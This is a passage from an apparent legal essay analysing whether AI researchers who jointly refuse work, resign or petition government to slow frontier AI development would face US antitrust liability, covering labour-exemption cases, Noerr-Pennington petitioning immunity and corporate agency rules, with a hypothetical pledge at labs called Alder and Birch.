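AI researchers who jointly refuse work may not need a new antitrust exemption, because Congress gave workers one in 1914 and widened it in 1932. People who hold this view point out that every strike is an agreement to withhold labor, and almost all strikes reduce what the employer can sell. If that were enough to violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, hardly any strike would be lawful. They conclude that researchers at Alder and Birch may jointly refuse a kind of work for the same reason that miners or dockers may.

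### From the Danbury hatters to the Norris-LaGuardia Act

The Sherman Act does not mention workers, but courts soon applied it to them. Loewe v. Lawlor (1908) alarmed unions most. A national hatters' union wanted every maker of fur hats to employ union labour. Dietrich Loewe, who owned a factory in Danbury, Connecticut, refused. The union then pressed wholesalers and their customers across the country to stop buying his hats, and the Supreme Court held that such a boycott could be a restraint of trade.

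Loewe had sued more than 200 of the union's members individually and tied up their homes and savings during the case. In Lawlor v. Loewe (1915), the Court upheld a trebled judgment of about $250,000 against them. Most of them had organised nothing, but the Court thought it enough that they kept paying dues when they knew, or ought to have known, what their officers were doing. The American Federation of Labor later asked its members to give an hour's pay towards the debt.

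Congress passed the Clayton Act in 1914. Section 6 declares that human labour is not a commodity and that the antitrust laws do not forbid workers' organisations or their lawful activities. Section 20 lists things workers may do in a dispute over terms or conditions of employment, such as stopping work, quitting, and peacefully persuading others to do the same, and provides that none of them breaks any federal law.

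The Supreme Court read these sections narrowly in Duplex Printing Press v. Deering (1921). A machinists' union in a dispute with a printing press manufacturer had organised a boycott among people who handled the presses elsewhere. The Court held that the Clayton Act protected only workers acting against their own employer. On that reading, the Act would not have protected staff at Alder who joined a dispute between Birch and its researchers.

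Congress responded with the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which bars federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labour disputes. A dispute can qualify even if the two sides are not employer and employee, and the Act covers people who work in the same industry or occupation. It shields acts such as agreeing with others to stop work. It also limits the kind of liability the hatters faced, because a member is not liable for others' unlawful acts without clear proof that she took part in, authorised or later approved them.

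### Why a strike that cuts output can be lawful

Apex Hosiery v. Leader (1940) arose from a strike far more violent than anything AI employees have proposed. Eight of the roughly 2,500 employees at a Philadelphia stocking factory belonged to the union. In May 1937, union members from other factories joined a sit-down strike there, changed the locks and wrecked machinery. They held the building for seven weeks and would not let the company ship 130,000 dozen pairs of finished stockings. A jury awarded the company damages, which were tripled to $711,932.55.

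The Supreme Court ruled that the company had no claim under the Sherman Act, although it might have had several under Pennsylvania law. The Court held that stopping a factory is not in itself a restraint of trade, even if the strikers know that goods will not reach customers. The plaintiff must show that the strikers intended to suppress competition in the market, or did suppress it, for instance by controlling prices. The Court added that agreements not to work, made to win demands from an employer, do not become illegal merely because they make that employer less able to compete.

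This part of Apex helps AI employees less than it seems to. The stocking factory supplied under 3 per cent of the industry's output, and the strikers wanted a union contract, not a reduction in supply. The Court distinguished a 1925 case in which miners had shut non-union pits in Arkansas to stop cheap coal from underselling coal from union mines. It had held that those miners violated the Sherman Act because their purpose was to keep the coal off the market. A pledge that covers two of the leading labs and is meant to keep certain models from being built looks more like the coal case.

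The employees would therefore want an exemption that applies even if their action does restrain trade. They can find one in United States v. Hutcheson (1941). The carpenters' and machinists' unions both claimed the job of installing machinery at the Anheuser-Busch brewery in St. Louis. When the company sided with the machinists, the carpenters struck, picketed, and asked union members and their friends not to buy the beer. The government prosecuted four officers of the carpenters' union.

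The Supreme Court threw out the indictment. It read the Sherman, Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts together and held that the conduct listed in section 20 is not an antitrust crime if the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. In that case, judges may not consider whether the union's goal is wise, or "the selfishness or unselfishness of the end".

That phrase helps people who refuse work for the public's sake, but it is in tension with the condition that workers act in their own interest. Lower courts have addressed this by asking whether the action is reasonably related to a legitimate union interest. Workers may also have unselfish motives, as long as part of the dispute concerns them as workers.

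The Supreme Court went further in Hunt v. Crumboch (1945). A Philadelphia trucking firm had kept working through a strike in which a union man was killed, and a jury acquitted one of the firm's partners of the killing. The union afterwards refused to admit the firm's drivers or let its members work there, even though the firm was now willing to employ union labour. The firm lost its contracts and could not get new ones in the city. The Court found no antitrust violation by five votes to four, reasoning that workers may accept, refuse or end employment, alone or together, for whatever reason they like.

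This case is probably the best precedent for AI employees, because the drivers' union was not asking for better pay or conditions. But one vote decided it, and Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that the exemption should protect only union action that benefits the members. He relied on American Medical Association v. United States (1943), in which doctors tried to stop a prepaid health plan from hiring physicians. The Court ruled that this was not a labour dispute because the doctors objected to the plan's way of doing business. A plaintiff would describe a campaign against frontier AI the same way. The researchers could answer that they are refusing work their own employers assigned them, whereas the doctors did not work for the plan and did not want to.

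### How workers lose the exemption

In Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3 (1945), electricians in New York City used strikes and boycotts to get contracts with local manufacturers and with the contractors who installed their equipment. The contractors agreed to buy only from manufacturers that employed union members, and those manufacturers agreed to sell in the city only to those contractors. The three groups then controlled the market together and excluded equipment from outside. Wages rose, hours fell, and some manufacturers charged far more for their goods in New York than for identical goods elsewhere.

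The Supreme Court said the union could have done its part lawfully by acting alone. The union lost the exemption by joining businesses that were suppressing competition among themselves. Employees who organise a pledge therefore have good reason to keep executives out of it. Anthropic's chief executive did little harm by signing the July petition to government alongside his staff, but his signature on a pledge to refuse work could turn a workers' agreement into a combination with a company.

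But most strikes aim at an agreement with an employer, which is a non-labour group. The statutes do not exempt such agreements, so the courts developed a second rule, usually called the nonstatutory exemption, to make collective bargaining possible. The Supreme Court set its limits in three cases.

In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), a small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large mine owners had agreed to impose high wages on small mines to drive them out of business. The Court held that a union may seek the same wages everywhere if that is its own policy, but loses its exemption if it promises one employer that it will impose them on others. AI employees may be pressed to make such a promise, because a lab that fears losing its lead will probably say that it accepts a limit only if its rivals do. Alder's researchers may hope that Birch's will win the same terms,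 but they risk losing the exemption if they promise Alder's managers to make that happen.

Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea, decided the same day, is more encouraging. Butchers in Chicago had a contract under which food stores sold fresh meat only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. A supermarket chain wanted to sell packaged meat in the evening without butchers on duty. The limit restricted sales to the public, but the Court upheld it because it was closely tied to the butchers' working hours. Justice Byron White's opinion relied on the trial court's finding that evening sales would mean either night work for butchers or more work for them during the day. He wrote that the chain would have had a much better case if stores could have sold meat at night without affecting the butchers. Workers may therefore bargain for a limit on a product when it actually protects their working conditions.

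That link was missing in Connell Construction v. Plumbers Local 100 (1975). A plumbers' union in Dallas picketed a building contractor until it agreed to hire only plumbing firms that had contracts with the union. The union did not represent the contractor's employees or want to. The Supreme Court refused the exemption because the agreement shut non-union firms out of a market even if they competed through efficiency rather than lower wages.

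The nonstatutory exemption can also help employers against strikers. *Key Development in the Nonstatutory Labor Exemption to the Antitrust Law* (Cernak, 2026) reports that a court recently used it to dismiss a claim against the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons, which were negotiating separately with the same union. Their executives had discussed whether Albertsons would hire Kroger's workers, or solicit its pharmacy customers, if Kroger's staff went on strike. If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, rival labs bargaining with the same union might be able to discuss whether to hire each other's strikers. Labs without a union could not easily rely on the ruling.

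### Informal groups and contractors

Most AI researchers at American labs have no union. A 2022 ruling about jockeys suggests that they may not need one for their joint action to be exempt from antitrust law. The ruling, Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, came from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and most of New England.

Horse owners in Puerto Rico hired jockeys race by race and had paid them $20 a mount since 1989, about a fifth of the mainland rate. In 2016, after talks failed, 37 jockeys refused to ride for three days, and the track cancelled its races. The owners' association and the track sued the jockeys, their association and their spouses. A trial court ordered the jockeys back to work and later awarded $1,190,685 in treble damages. It held that the jockeys were independent contractors and so could not use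 the labour exemption.

The First Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. It broke the Hutcheson test into four parts. For the exemption to apply, a labour organisation must be acting in its own interest, during a labour dispute, and without combining with a non-labour group. The organisation must genuinely represent workers, but it does not need an employer or agency to recognise it as a union. On that point the court cited Washington Aluminum, a 1962 case that began when seven machinists with no union walked out of a freezing workshop.

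Contractors can qualify for the exemption too. The First Circuit said that what matters is whether people are bargaining over their labour or over goods. In a 1942 case, fishermen who tried to control the sale of their catch to canneries could not use the exemption because they were selling fish, whereas jockeys sell only their riding. A freelance engineer who tunes models for Alder by the hour is in much the same position as the jockeys, but a small company that licenses its own model to Alder is closer to the fishermen.

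The ruling also weakens the comparison with the trial lawyers. In the First Circuit's view, their status as independent practitioners would not have been enough to disqualify them from the labour exemption, and the court noted that nobody had argued the exemption in their case.

The Supreme Court declined to review the jockeys' case in 2023. The First Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in that circuit, which does not include California. Another appeals court had earlier ruled against a group of self-employed farriers, but the First Circuit distinguished that case because the farriers sold horseshoes as well as labour. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of contractors to the First Circuit's in a policy statement of January 2025, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who became its chair days later. The statement does not bind private plaintiffs.

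Others want to apply the ruling more widely. Hill argues in a New York University law journal that it lets professional wrestlers organise and strike without antitrust liability. AI researchers' case is simpler in that most are plainly employees, but it is harder because they may not be seeking better pay or conditions for themselves, as wrestlers and jockeys are.

An informal group has disadvantages even if it qualifies for the exemption. In American Steel Erectors v. Local Union No. 7 (2008), five non-union steel firms sued an ironworkers' union in New England. The First Circuit noted that the trial court had dismissed one individual defendant on the ground that union agents are not personally liable to outsiders for what they do on the union's behalf in collective bargaining. The organisers of a pledge have no union to protect them in this way. Qualifying also did not spare the jockeys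 a large judgment, which stood for more than two years before the appeals court overturned it.

Prosecutors have lately focused more on employers. In April 2025, for example, a jury convicted a man of conspiring to fix nurses' wages. *Antitrust at Work* (Roberti, Raut and Buckman, 2025) describes a decade of cases against companies and managers accused of holding down wages or agreeing not to hire one another's staff. It finds few cases against organised labour in the decades after the Norris-LaGuardia Act.

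### Whether a demand to slow a product is a labour dispute

A demand to slow AI development might not concern the researchers' own employment. The closest Supreme Court case is Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association (1982). In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the dockworkers' union announced that its members would handle no Soviet cargo. Dockworkers in Jacksonville, Florida, refused to load acid for making fertiliser, which the government's embargo did not cover at the time. Their contract forbade strikes for any cause, and the employer asked a federal court to order them back to work.

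The Supreme Court held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act barred such an order while an arbitrator considered the contract. The dockers' motives were political, but their disagreement with their employer over whether they had to do the work was a labour dispute. The Court feared that a rule based on motive would have judges deciding which strikes had legitimate aims, as they had before 1932. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented because he thought the dispute was purely political, since no change to the dockers' terms of employment would have persuaded them to load the ships.

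AI researchers have a better answer to Burger than the dockers did. The employer in Jacksonville could not withdraw the Soviet army from Afghanistan, but Alder can cancel a training run. The researchers would also be refusing work they consider dangerous in itself, whereas the dockers would have loaded the acid for any other country.

Two features of the decision limit its use. The majority relied on the disagreement over the no-strike clause, and AI researchers generally have no collective contract that could contain one. In a footnote, the Court said that refusing particular assignments might be a labour dispute even without such a clause, but left the question open. The case also concerned an injunction, not antitrust immunity. The Court called it a "very different question" whether a group acts as a labour group for antitrust purposes.

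The First Circuit has given two answers. In Allied International v. International Longshoremen's Association (1981), which concerned the same boycott as Jacksonville, it held that a protest against Soviet policy served no legitimate union interest and so fell outside the exemption, though it still found no antitrust violation. In the jockeys' case, it relied on Jacksonville in an antitrust suit, saying that political motives make no difference as long as an employment relationship, broadly understood, is at the core of the controversy. The decisions can be reconciled because the jockeys wanted more money from people who could pay it, while the dockers had no complaint against anyone they worked for.

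Researchers who want to slow AI down fall somewhere between the two, and where they fall depends largely on what they ask for. The estimates below assume that the employees act alone and mean what they write.

| Demand | What it has to do with their jobs | Chance that a court finds a labour dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs when a model takes over research tasks | Job security | High |
| No training run that requires staff to be on call every night for a month | Hours and workload | High |
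| Secure facilities for staff who test models on dangerous biology | Safety at work | High |
| A right to refuse assignments on models that no outside tester has examined | Their own duties | Fair, but untested |
| No company may build a model above a certain size | No stated connection | Low |

Workers' demands about job security can extend to what they are asked to build or install. In National Woodwork v. NLRB (1967), the Supreme Court let carpenters refuse to hang factory-made doors to preserve work they had traditionally done on site. That was a labour law case rather than an antitrust case, but it supports an argument that few campaigners for slower AI have used. If Alder plans to replace its researchers with a model that does research, the researchers protect their jobs by refusing to build it.

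An argument based on safety is harder to make. Researchers who think advanced AI could kill everyone have a personal interest in preventing that, but a court would probably see it as an interest they share with the rest of the public. A risk they face because of their work, such as exposure to pathogens or threats from strangers, is much easier to treat as a condition of employment.

Courts also tend to treat what a company makes as its managers' decision. In First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981), the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain with a union over its decision to stop serving a customer, even though the decision cost jobs. But a labour dispute can exist over something an employer has no duty to bargain over. In a 1960 case, a railway planned to close little-used stations, and the telegraphers' union demanded a veto over job cuts. The Court held that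 this was a labour dispute under the Norris-LaGuardia Act.

### A pledge by 300 researchers, worded in two ways

Suppose 180 researchers at Alder and 120 at Birch oppose training runs in which one model designs and trains the next with little human supervision. They draft a pledge that takes effect once 300 people have signed.

In the first draft, the signers seek a limit on the product. They will stop all work on 1 March unless both companies promise never to train or sell a model made in this way.

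The second draft is about the signers' own work. From 1 March they will not take part in such a run unless people review every stage and any team member can halt it without punishment. They ask each company to write this into its job descriptions, and they offer to continue all their other work.

Both groups of signers could probably qualify as a labour organisation, especially if they elect a few people to speak for them about their work. Neither group acts with a non-labour group as long as no executive, investor or customer joins. Having an outside charity count the signatures is a small risk, and it would be safer for the researchers to count them themselves. Working for two companies should not disqualify the signers, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act covers people in the same industry.

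The drafts differ on the other two parts of the test. In the product version, the signers ask for nothing that concerns their jobs, so they would have to argue that what a researcher has to build is her main condition of employment. A judge could accept this. But the signers also demand that Alder and Birch not sell a product, and this demand would apply even if neither company ever asked a signer to work on it. That part of the demand looks like the doctors' objection to a way of doing business.

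In the work version, the signers and their employers disagree over assignments, supervision and discipline. That is close to the situation the Supreme Court described in its Jacksonville footnote, and it gives the signers an interest of their own. The signers would probably win, although no court decision guarantees it.

The two drafts might stop the same training runs. A plaintiff would say that the second is really the same as the first, and would look for proof in the organisers' messages. If an organiser had written that the request about job descriptions was only there to satisfy the lawyers, the judge might well agree with the plaintiff. Mixed motives are less dangerous, because the Court in Jacksonville expected many strikes to have both political and workplace aims and did not want judges to separate them. The signers can say openly that they fear for the public, provided that they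 also want the working conditions they ask for and would go back to the work if they got them.

Even without the exemption, the product version would be illegal only if the plaintiff proved an unreasonable restraint of trade. The signers would cite Hunt and the Soviet cargo case, in which the First Circuit said that a mere refusal to work by union members, acting without businesses and with no anticompetitive aim, would rarely violate the Sherman Act. The plaintiff would answer that keeping a product off the market is an anticompetitive aim, and would cite the coal case and the trial lawyers' case. Nobody can say with much confidence who would win, which is a good reason to choose the other wording.

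If the exemption applies, it covers the pledge from the day people sign it, regardless of the threshold, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act protects agreements to stop work as well as the stoppages themselves. California's antitrust statute also provides that labour is not a commodity, which should help against a claim under state law. The exemption does not cover other wrongs, such as breach of contract or sabotage.

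### Coordinated resignations

The same 300 people might instead promise to resign. Section 20 of the Clayton Act protects quitting, alone or together, and the Court in Hunt repeated that workers may jointly end their employment. A federal court would almost never order them to stay. But section 20 applies only in a labour dispute, so the wording of the promise matters here too.

If the researchers threaten to leave unless they get the right to halt unsupervised runs, they are in much the same position as the signers of the work version. If they threaten to leave unless both companies drop a product, they have the same weakness as the signers of the product version. Many people who resign over safety just want to leave and make no demand. In that case there may be no labour dispute, because nobody is negotiating, so the exemption might not apply.

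Researchers who resigned together would still have a strong defence. The Supreme Court said in Apex that limits on the sale of employees' own services are not in themselves restraints of trade. Each company would also be free to hire replacements and carry on, so a plaintiff would find it harder to show that the resignations restrained competition in AI models. If the researchers joined rival labs or started a new one, they might increase competition.

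The legal risk grows if the researchers agree to do more than leave. An agreement that none of the 300 will ever work for a frontier lab again would keep scarce skills from the whole industry and would have little to do with the terms of any job. Pressing other people to refuse jobs at those labs would make the group's conduct even more like that of the doctors, whom the Court faulted for trying to prevent anyone from working for the health plan. Researchers who want to leave together are safer if each remains free to take any job afterwards.

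## The view that petitions and public statements are protected

Employees who only ask the government to act do not need the labour exemption, because petitioning immunity covers joint requests to government, even from competitors who want a rule that would limit competition. People who hold this view point out that AI employees have so far mostly written letters, and that the Constitution guarantees free speech and the right to petition. They are right about letters to government, but the immunity gives much less protection to letters to companies and almost none to refusals to work. Like the labour exemption, it does not prevent dismissal, which depends on other rules, including state laws on employees' political activity.

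### The railroads and the truckers

The immunity comes from a dispute between railroads and truckers. Around 1950, 24 eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt long-distance trucking. The firm wrote much of the material and passed it off as the views of independent citizens' groups. Pennsylvania's governor then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued under the Sherman Act and won in the lower courts.

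The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961). It held that people may jointly try to persuade a legislature or the executive to take action that would restrain trade or create a monopoly. The Court reasoned that when a valid law restrains trade, the restraint is the government's act, which the Sherman Act does not forbid. An agreement to ask for such a law also differs from price fixing because the people who join it don't give up any freedom to trade. The Court added that officials need to hear what people want, and that those with money at stake often have the most useful information. Because a ban on joint petitions would raise constitutional problems, the Court would not assume that Congress had intended one.

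The trial court found that the railroads' only aim was to destroy the truckers as competitors. The Supreme Court said the railroads were immune despite that aim, their deception, and the customers the truckers lost. By that reasoning, a plaintiff could not defeat the immunity by showing that AI employees who petition for a slowdown hold shares that might gain from one.

The "Pennington" in Noerr-Pennington comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), which also limits the labour exemption. The miners' union and the large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. Small mines then found it hard to compete for that business. The trial judge told the jury that the approach to the Secretary was legal unless it was part of a conspiracy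 to drive small mines out. The Supreme Court ruled that this instruction was wrong because joint efforts to influence officials are lawful even as part of a broader scheme that violates the Sherman Act. It also ruled that a small coal company could not recover damages for the Secretary's decision.

The Court in Noerr made an exception for a campaign that is a "mere sham", one that pretends to seek government action but is really a direct attack on a competitor's business. In City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising (1991), it gave the example of filing frivolous objections to a rival's licence just to cause expense and delay. AI employees who truly want the law they ask for do not fall under this exception, however poor their chances. A sincere request does not become a sham because an official opposes it, as the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did in September 2026 when he said "We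 can't pause" because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The largest petition by AI employees so far, *Pacing the Frontier*, fits this doctrine closely. Published on 28 July 2026, it says that leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI capabilities will then grow too fast for people to understand or control the systems. It argues that society may need a way to buy time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

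The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). It had 1,273 two days later (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and more than 1,300 by 4 August (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

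The signers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. Some of the companies' leaders responded by signing, including Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. None of this committed any company to anything, and the statement's website presents the signers' comments as personal views.

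*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the statement's signers want mechanisms ready for future use and do not ask anyone to change pace now. Some of the press, including ABC7 in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the statement as a demand to slow down at once. The signers also promised nothing to each other. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to find an agreement in restraint of trade even if petitioning immunity did not exist.

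The reference to an international effort should not matter, because the request goes to the US government. Immunity is somewhat less certain for a joint letter to a foreign government. A federal appeals court extended the immunity to such requests in Coastal States Marketing v. Hunt (1983), but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

### Using a petition as evidence

A lawful petition can still be used as evidence at trial. In a footnote to Pennington, the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose and character of other dealings and is not unduly prejudicial. But a jury may not find a conspiracy from the lobbying alone, so the plaintiff needs separate proof of an agreement.

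This limit would affect the Buist plaintiffs, who trace the alleged pact among AI companies to the July statement. The statement could add to the evidence that no lab would slow down alone, but it does not show that any lab made a deal. The companies could cite the statement in their own defence, since people who ask the government to help develop coordination tools presumably think those tools do not exist yet. The judge could also exclude the statement if jurors seemed likely to punish the companies for the petition itself.

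The personal comments published next to the statement are riskier than its text. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That is a suggestion to companies, so the immunity may not cover it. One person's opinion is far from an agreement, but organisers of future petitions could ask signers to comment only on what the government should do. Organisers should also keep other business out of their planning calls, because the immunity does not cover it. For example, it would not protect a researcher at Alder who told Birch staff on such a call when Alder's next model will come out.

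### A joint brief to a court

AI employees have also petitioned a court. In March 2026, Anthropic sued the federal government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that employees of Google and OpenAI had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The brief had 37 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They signed as individuals, not for their employers.

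Petitioning immunity extends to courts and agencies, but the sham exception matters more there. In California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited (1972), some highway carriers had jointly opposed their rivals' applications for operating rights. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the rivals' antitrust suit to proceed because it alleged that the carriers had opposed applications regardless of merit, to keep the rivals from getting a hearing. The Court later held in Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993) that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it.

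The employees' brief carries very little antitrust risk. It supported a serious claim, and its signers wanted the court to lift a burden from one of their employers' competitors. Lifting that burden would increase competition, if it affected competition at all.

The railroads in Noerr deceived the public and kept their immunity, but the Supreme Court has since said that deceiving a court or agency can lead to antitrust liability. The scope of that liability is unsettled. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), in a brief about Merck's mumps vaccine, asked the Court to clarify whether people who knowingly make false statements to a court or agency keep their immunity. Employees who file a brief or respond to an agency's consultation should therefore check their facts at least as carefully as they would for an open letter.

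### Asking the companies to agree on a pace

Suppose the same people had sent their July statement to their own companies and asked them to agree on a maximum pace of development. The companies, rather than a government, would then decide whether to restrain trade, so the immunity would not cover any agreement they made. If the companies ignored the statement, ordinary signers would probably have done nothing unlawful, because they would only have asked for an agreement. If the companies accepted, a plaintiff could present the statement as the proposal that started a conspiracy. The chief executives who signed would be most exposed, because rivals could take their signatures as an offer.

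The First Amendment would still protect much of what such a letter might contain, such as the opinion that AI development is moving too fast, but it does not protect speech that is part of an illegal restraint of trade. In Giboney v. Empire Storage (1949), a union of ice peddlers picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to non-union peddlers. Agreeing would have violated Missouri's antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing even though it was peaceful. A public letter exerts less pressure than a picket line, but its legal risk rises as it becomes more specific, because a letter that names the companies, the limit and the starting date is close to a draft contract.

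The state legislators' September call for a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026) would not make such an agreement immune. Petitioning immunity covers requests to government, not private agreements that officials request.

Employees could pursue the same aim more safely by asking Congress to set the pace, or to let companies negotiate one under an agency's supervision. The request would be immune from antitrust liability even if it included an antitrust exemption for the companies, but the companies could not rely on that exemption until Congress granted it.

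### Private standards that governments copy

Some requests go to private bodies whose rules later become law. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls. Steel conduit companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The companies paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies at the annual meeting to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

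The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case as *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The largest steel conduit producer argued that its real aim was to influence the governments that would copy the code. The Court voted seven to two to deny it immunity for the harm that the code itself caused in the market, apart from any law. The Court would not treat the association as a legislature, because no government had given it authority and some of its voters had a financial interest in the result. A jury had awarded $3.8 million before trebling, even though it found that the producer acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe.

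AI safety standards could raise the same problem. Suppose staff from Alder and Birch fill a standards committee with colleagues and vote through a rule against models above a certain size. If customers then refuse to buy from a third lab whose model exceeds the limit, that lab could sue over the lost sales. The employees would be much safer if they only presented evidence to the committee and left the vote to people with no financial stake.

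The immunity can still apply if the harm comes from a government's decision to adopt the standard. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made this distinction in Geomatrix v. NSF International (2023), a case about standards for wastewater systems. The law firm A&O Shearman has analysed the case.

### Stopping work to persuade the government

In Allied Tube, the U.S. Supreme Court also said that companies could not claim immunity for cutting output to draw attention to their industry's troubles and prompt new laws, however sincerely they wanted the laws. Two years later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court applied the same reasoning to lawyers who refused cases until the city raised their pay. An antitrust handbook chapter, *What encompasses petitioning?*, calls such boycotts "forced petitioning". The restraint in Noerr would have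 come from the laws that the railroads wanted, whereas the lawyers' boycott itself restrained trade before anyone had legislated.

If 300 researchers at Alder and Birch write to Congress asking for a licensing law and stop training new models until it passes, the letter is immune but the stoppage is not. They would need the labour exemption for the stoppage, and it might not apply because they want something from Congress that neither employer can grant. They could safely hold a rally or spend a day of leave lobbying instead.

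### Whether a stoppage would count as a political boycott

The researchers' remaining argument would be that their stoppage is political expression, like the boycott in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982). In March 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, gave white officials a list of demands that included desegregated schools and Black police officers. When they received no satisfactory answer, several hundred people voted to boycott the county's white merchants. The merchants sued, and a state court held 130 defendants jointly liable for about $1.25 million, partly under Mississippi's antitrust statute.

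The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott even though the organisers had meant the merchants to lose money. Mississippi could make people pay for losses caused by violence, but not for those caused by peaceful persuasion. The Court also held that a plaintiff who seeks to hold someone liable for belonging to a group must show that the group had unlawful aims and that the person specifically intended to further them. This rule could help someone who signed a public statement and knew nothing of a later plan to stop work.

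A stoppage over AI risk resembles the Mississippi boycott in motive, because the participants want to protect the public and may ask for nothing for themselves. But its form is much closer to that of the lawyers' boycott, because AI researchers supply work that their companies need to compete, while the residents of Claiborne County were customers choosing where to shop. The residents were also demanding equality that the Constitution promises, and no court has recognised a similar right to slower AI development. The Court rejected a First Amendment defence from dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo for political reasons in the same year that it decided Claiborne Hardware.

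A court would therefore probably treat a coordinated stoppage as economic conduct, although no precedent settles the matter. Researchers who took unpaid leave, gave up their shares and asked for no benefit would have the best chance of a different result, because they would lack the trial lawyers' financial motive.

A customer boycott would have a stronger claim to constitutional protection. In Missouri v. National Organization for Women (1980), a federal appeals court held that a women's rights group did not violate antitrust law by urging other organisations not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. A campaign to cancel AI subscriptions until Congress requires safety tests would be similar, provided that rival AI companies did not organise it to win customers from each other.

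## Whether an agreement among employees counts as one among their companies

If Alder's chief scientist and one of Birch's founders sign the same pledge as 300 researchers, a court could treat it as an agreement among workers or as an agreement between the two companies. Much of the disagreement over whether a slowdown breaks antitrust law is about who is acting, because people who rely on the labour exemption have workers in mind, while those who think a slowdown is illegal mostly have companies in mind.

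If the signers acted for their companies, the companies may owe treble damages, and the workers who joined them may fail the Hutcheson test for the labour exemption. Senior signers can also be personally liable. In United States v. Wise (1962), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can charge a corporate officer under section 1 for knowingly taking part in a violation, even if he acted only on the company's behalf.

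### How staff can commit a company

Courts use the ordinary rules of agency to decide whether an employee's act is also the company's. An employee has actual authority to do something if the company has told her she may, either expressly or by giving her a job that includes it. For example, Alder's head of research has actual authority to negotiate a pause with Birch if the board sends her to do so.

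A company can even be liable for acts it forbade. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, agreed to favour suppliers who gave money to an association that promoted the city to convention organisers. Hilton's local managers told their purchasing agent to stay out of it, but he threatened to stop buying from a supplier anyway. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld Hilton's criminal conviction because dealing with suppliers was the agent's job. An Alder engineer who stops work in protest is in a very different position, since nobody hired her to halt training runs and she is acting against her employer's wishes.

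A company may be legally responsible for what someone says without its permission if the company's own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that the person speaks for it. This is called apparent authority.

### The boiler code case

The U.S. Supreme Court made apparent authority a basis for antitrust liability in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society, a nonprofit with over 90,000 members, published more than 400 engineering codes, and volunteers from industry did much of the work. Forty-six states had adopted its boiler code, which required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low enough to risk an explosion.

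McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking the society whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

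The society's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as they normally did with such questions, so he wrote the reply to his own inquiry. He warned that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. A full-time employee signed the reply on the society's stationery without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

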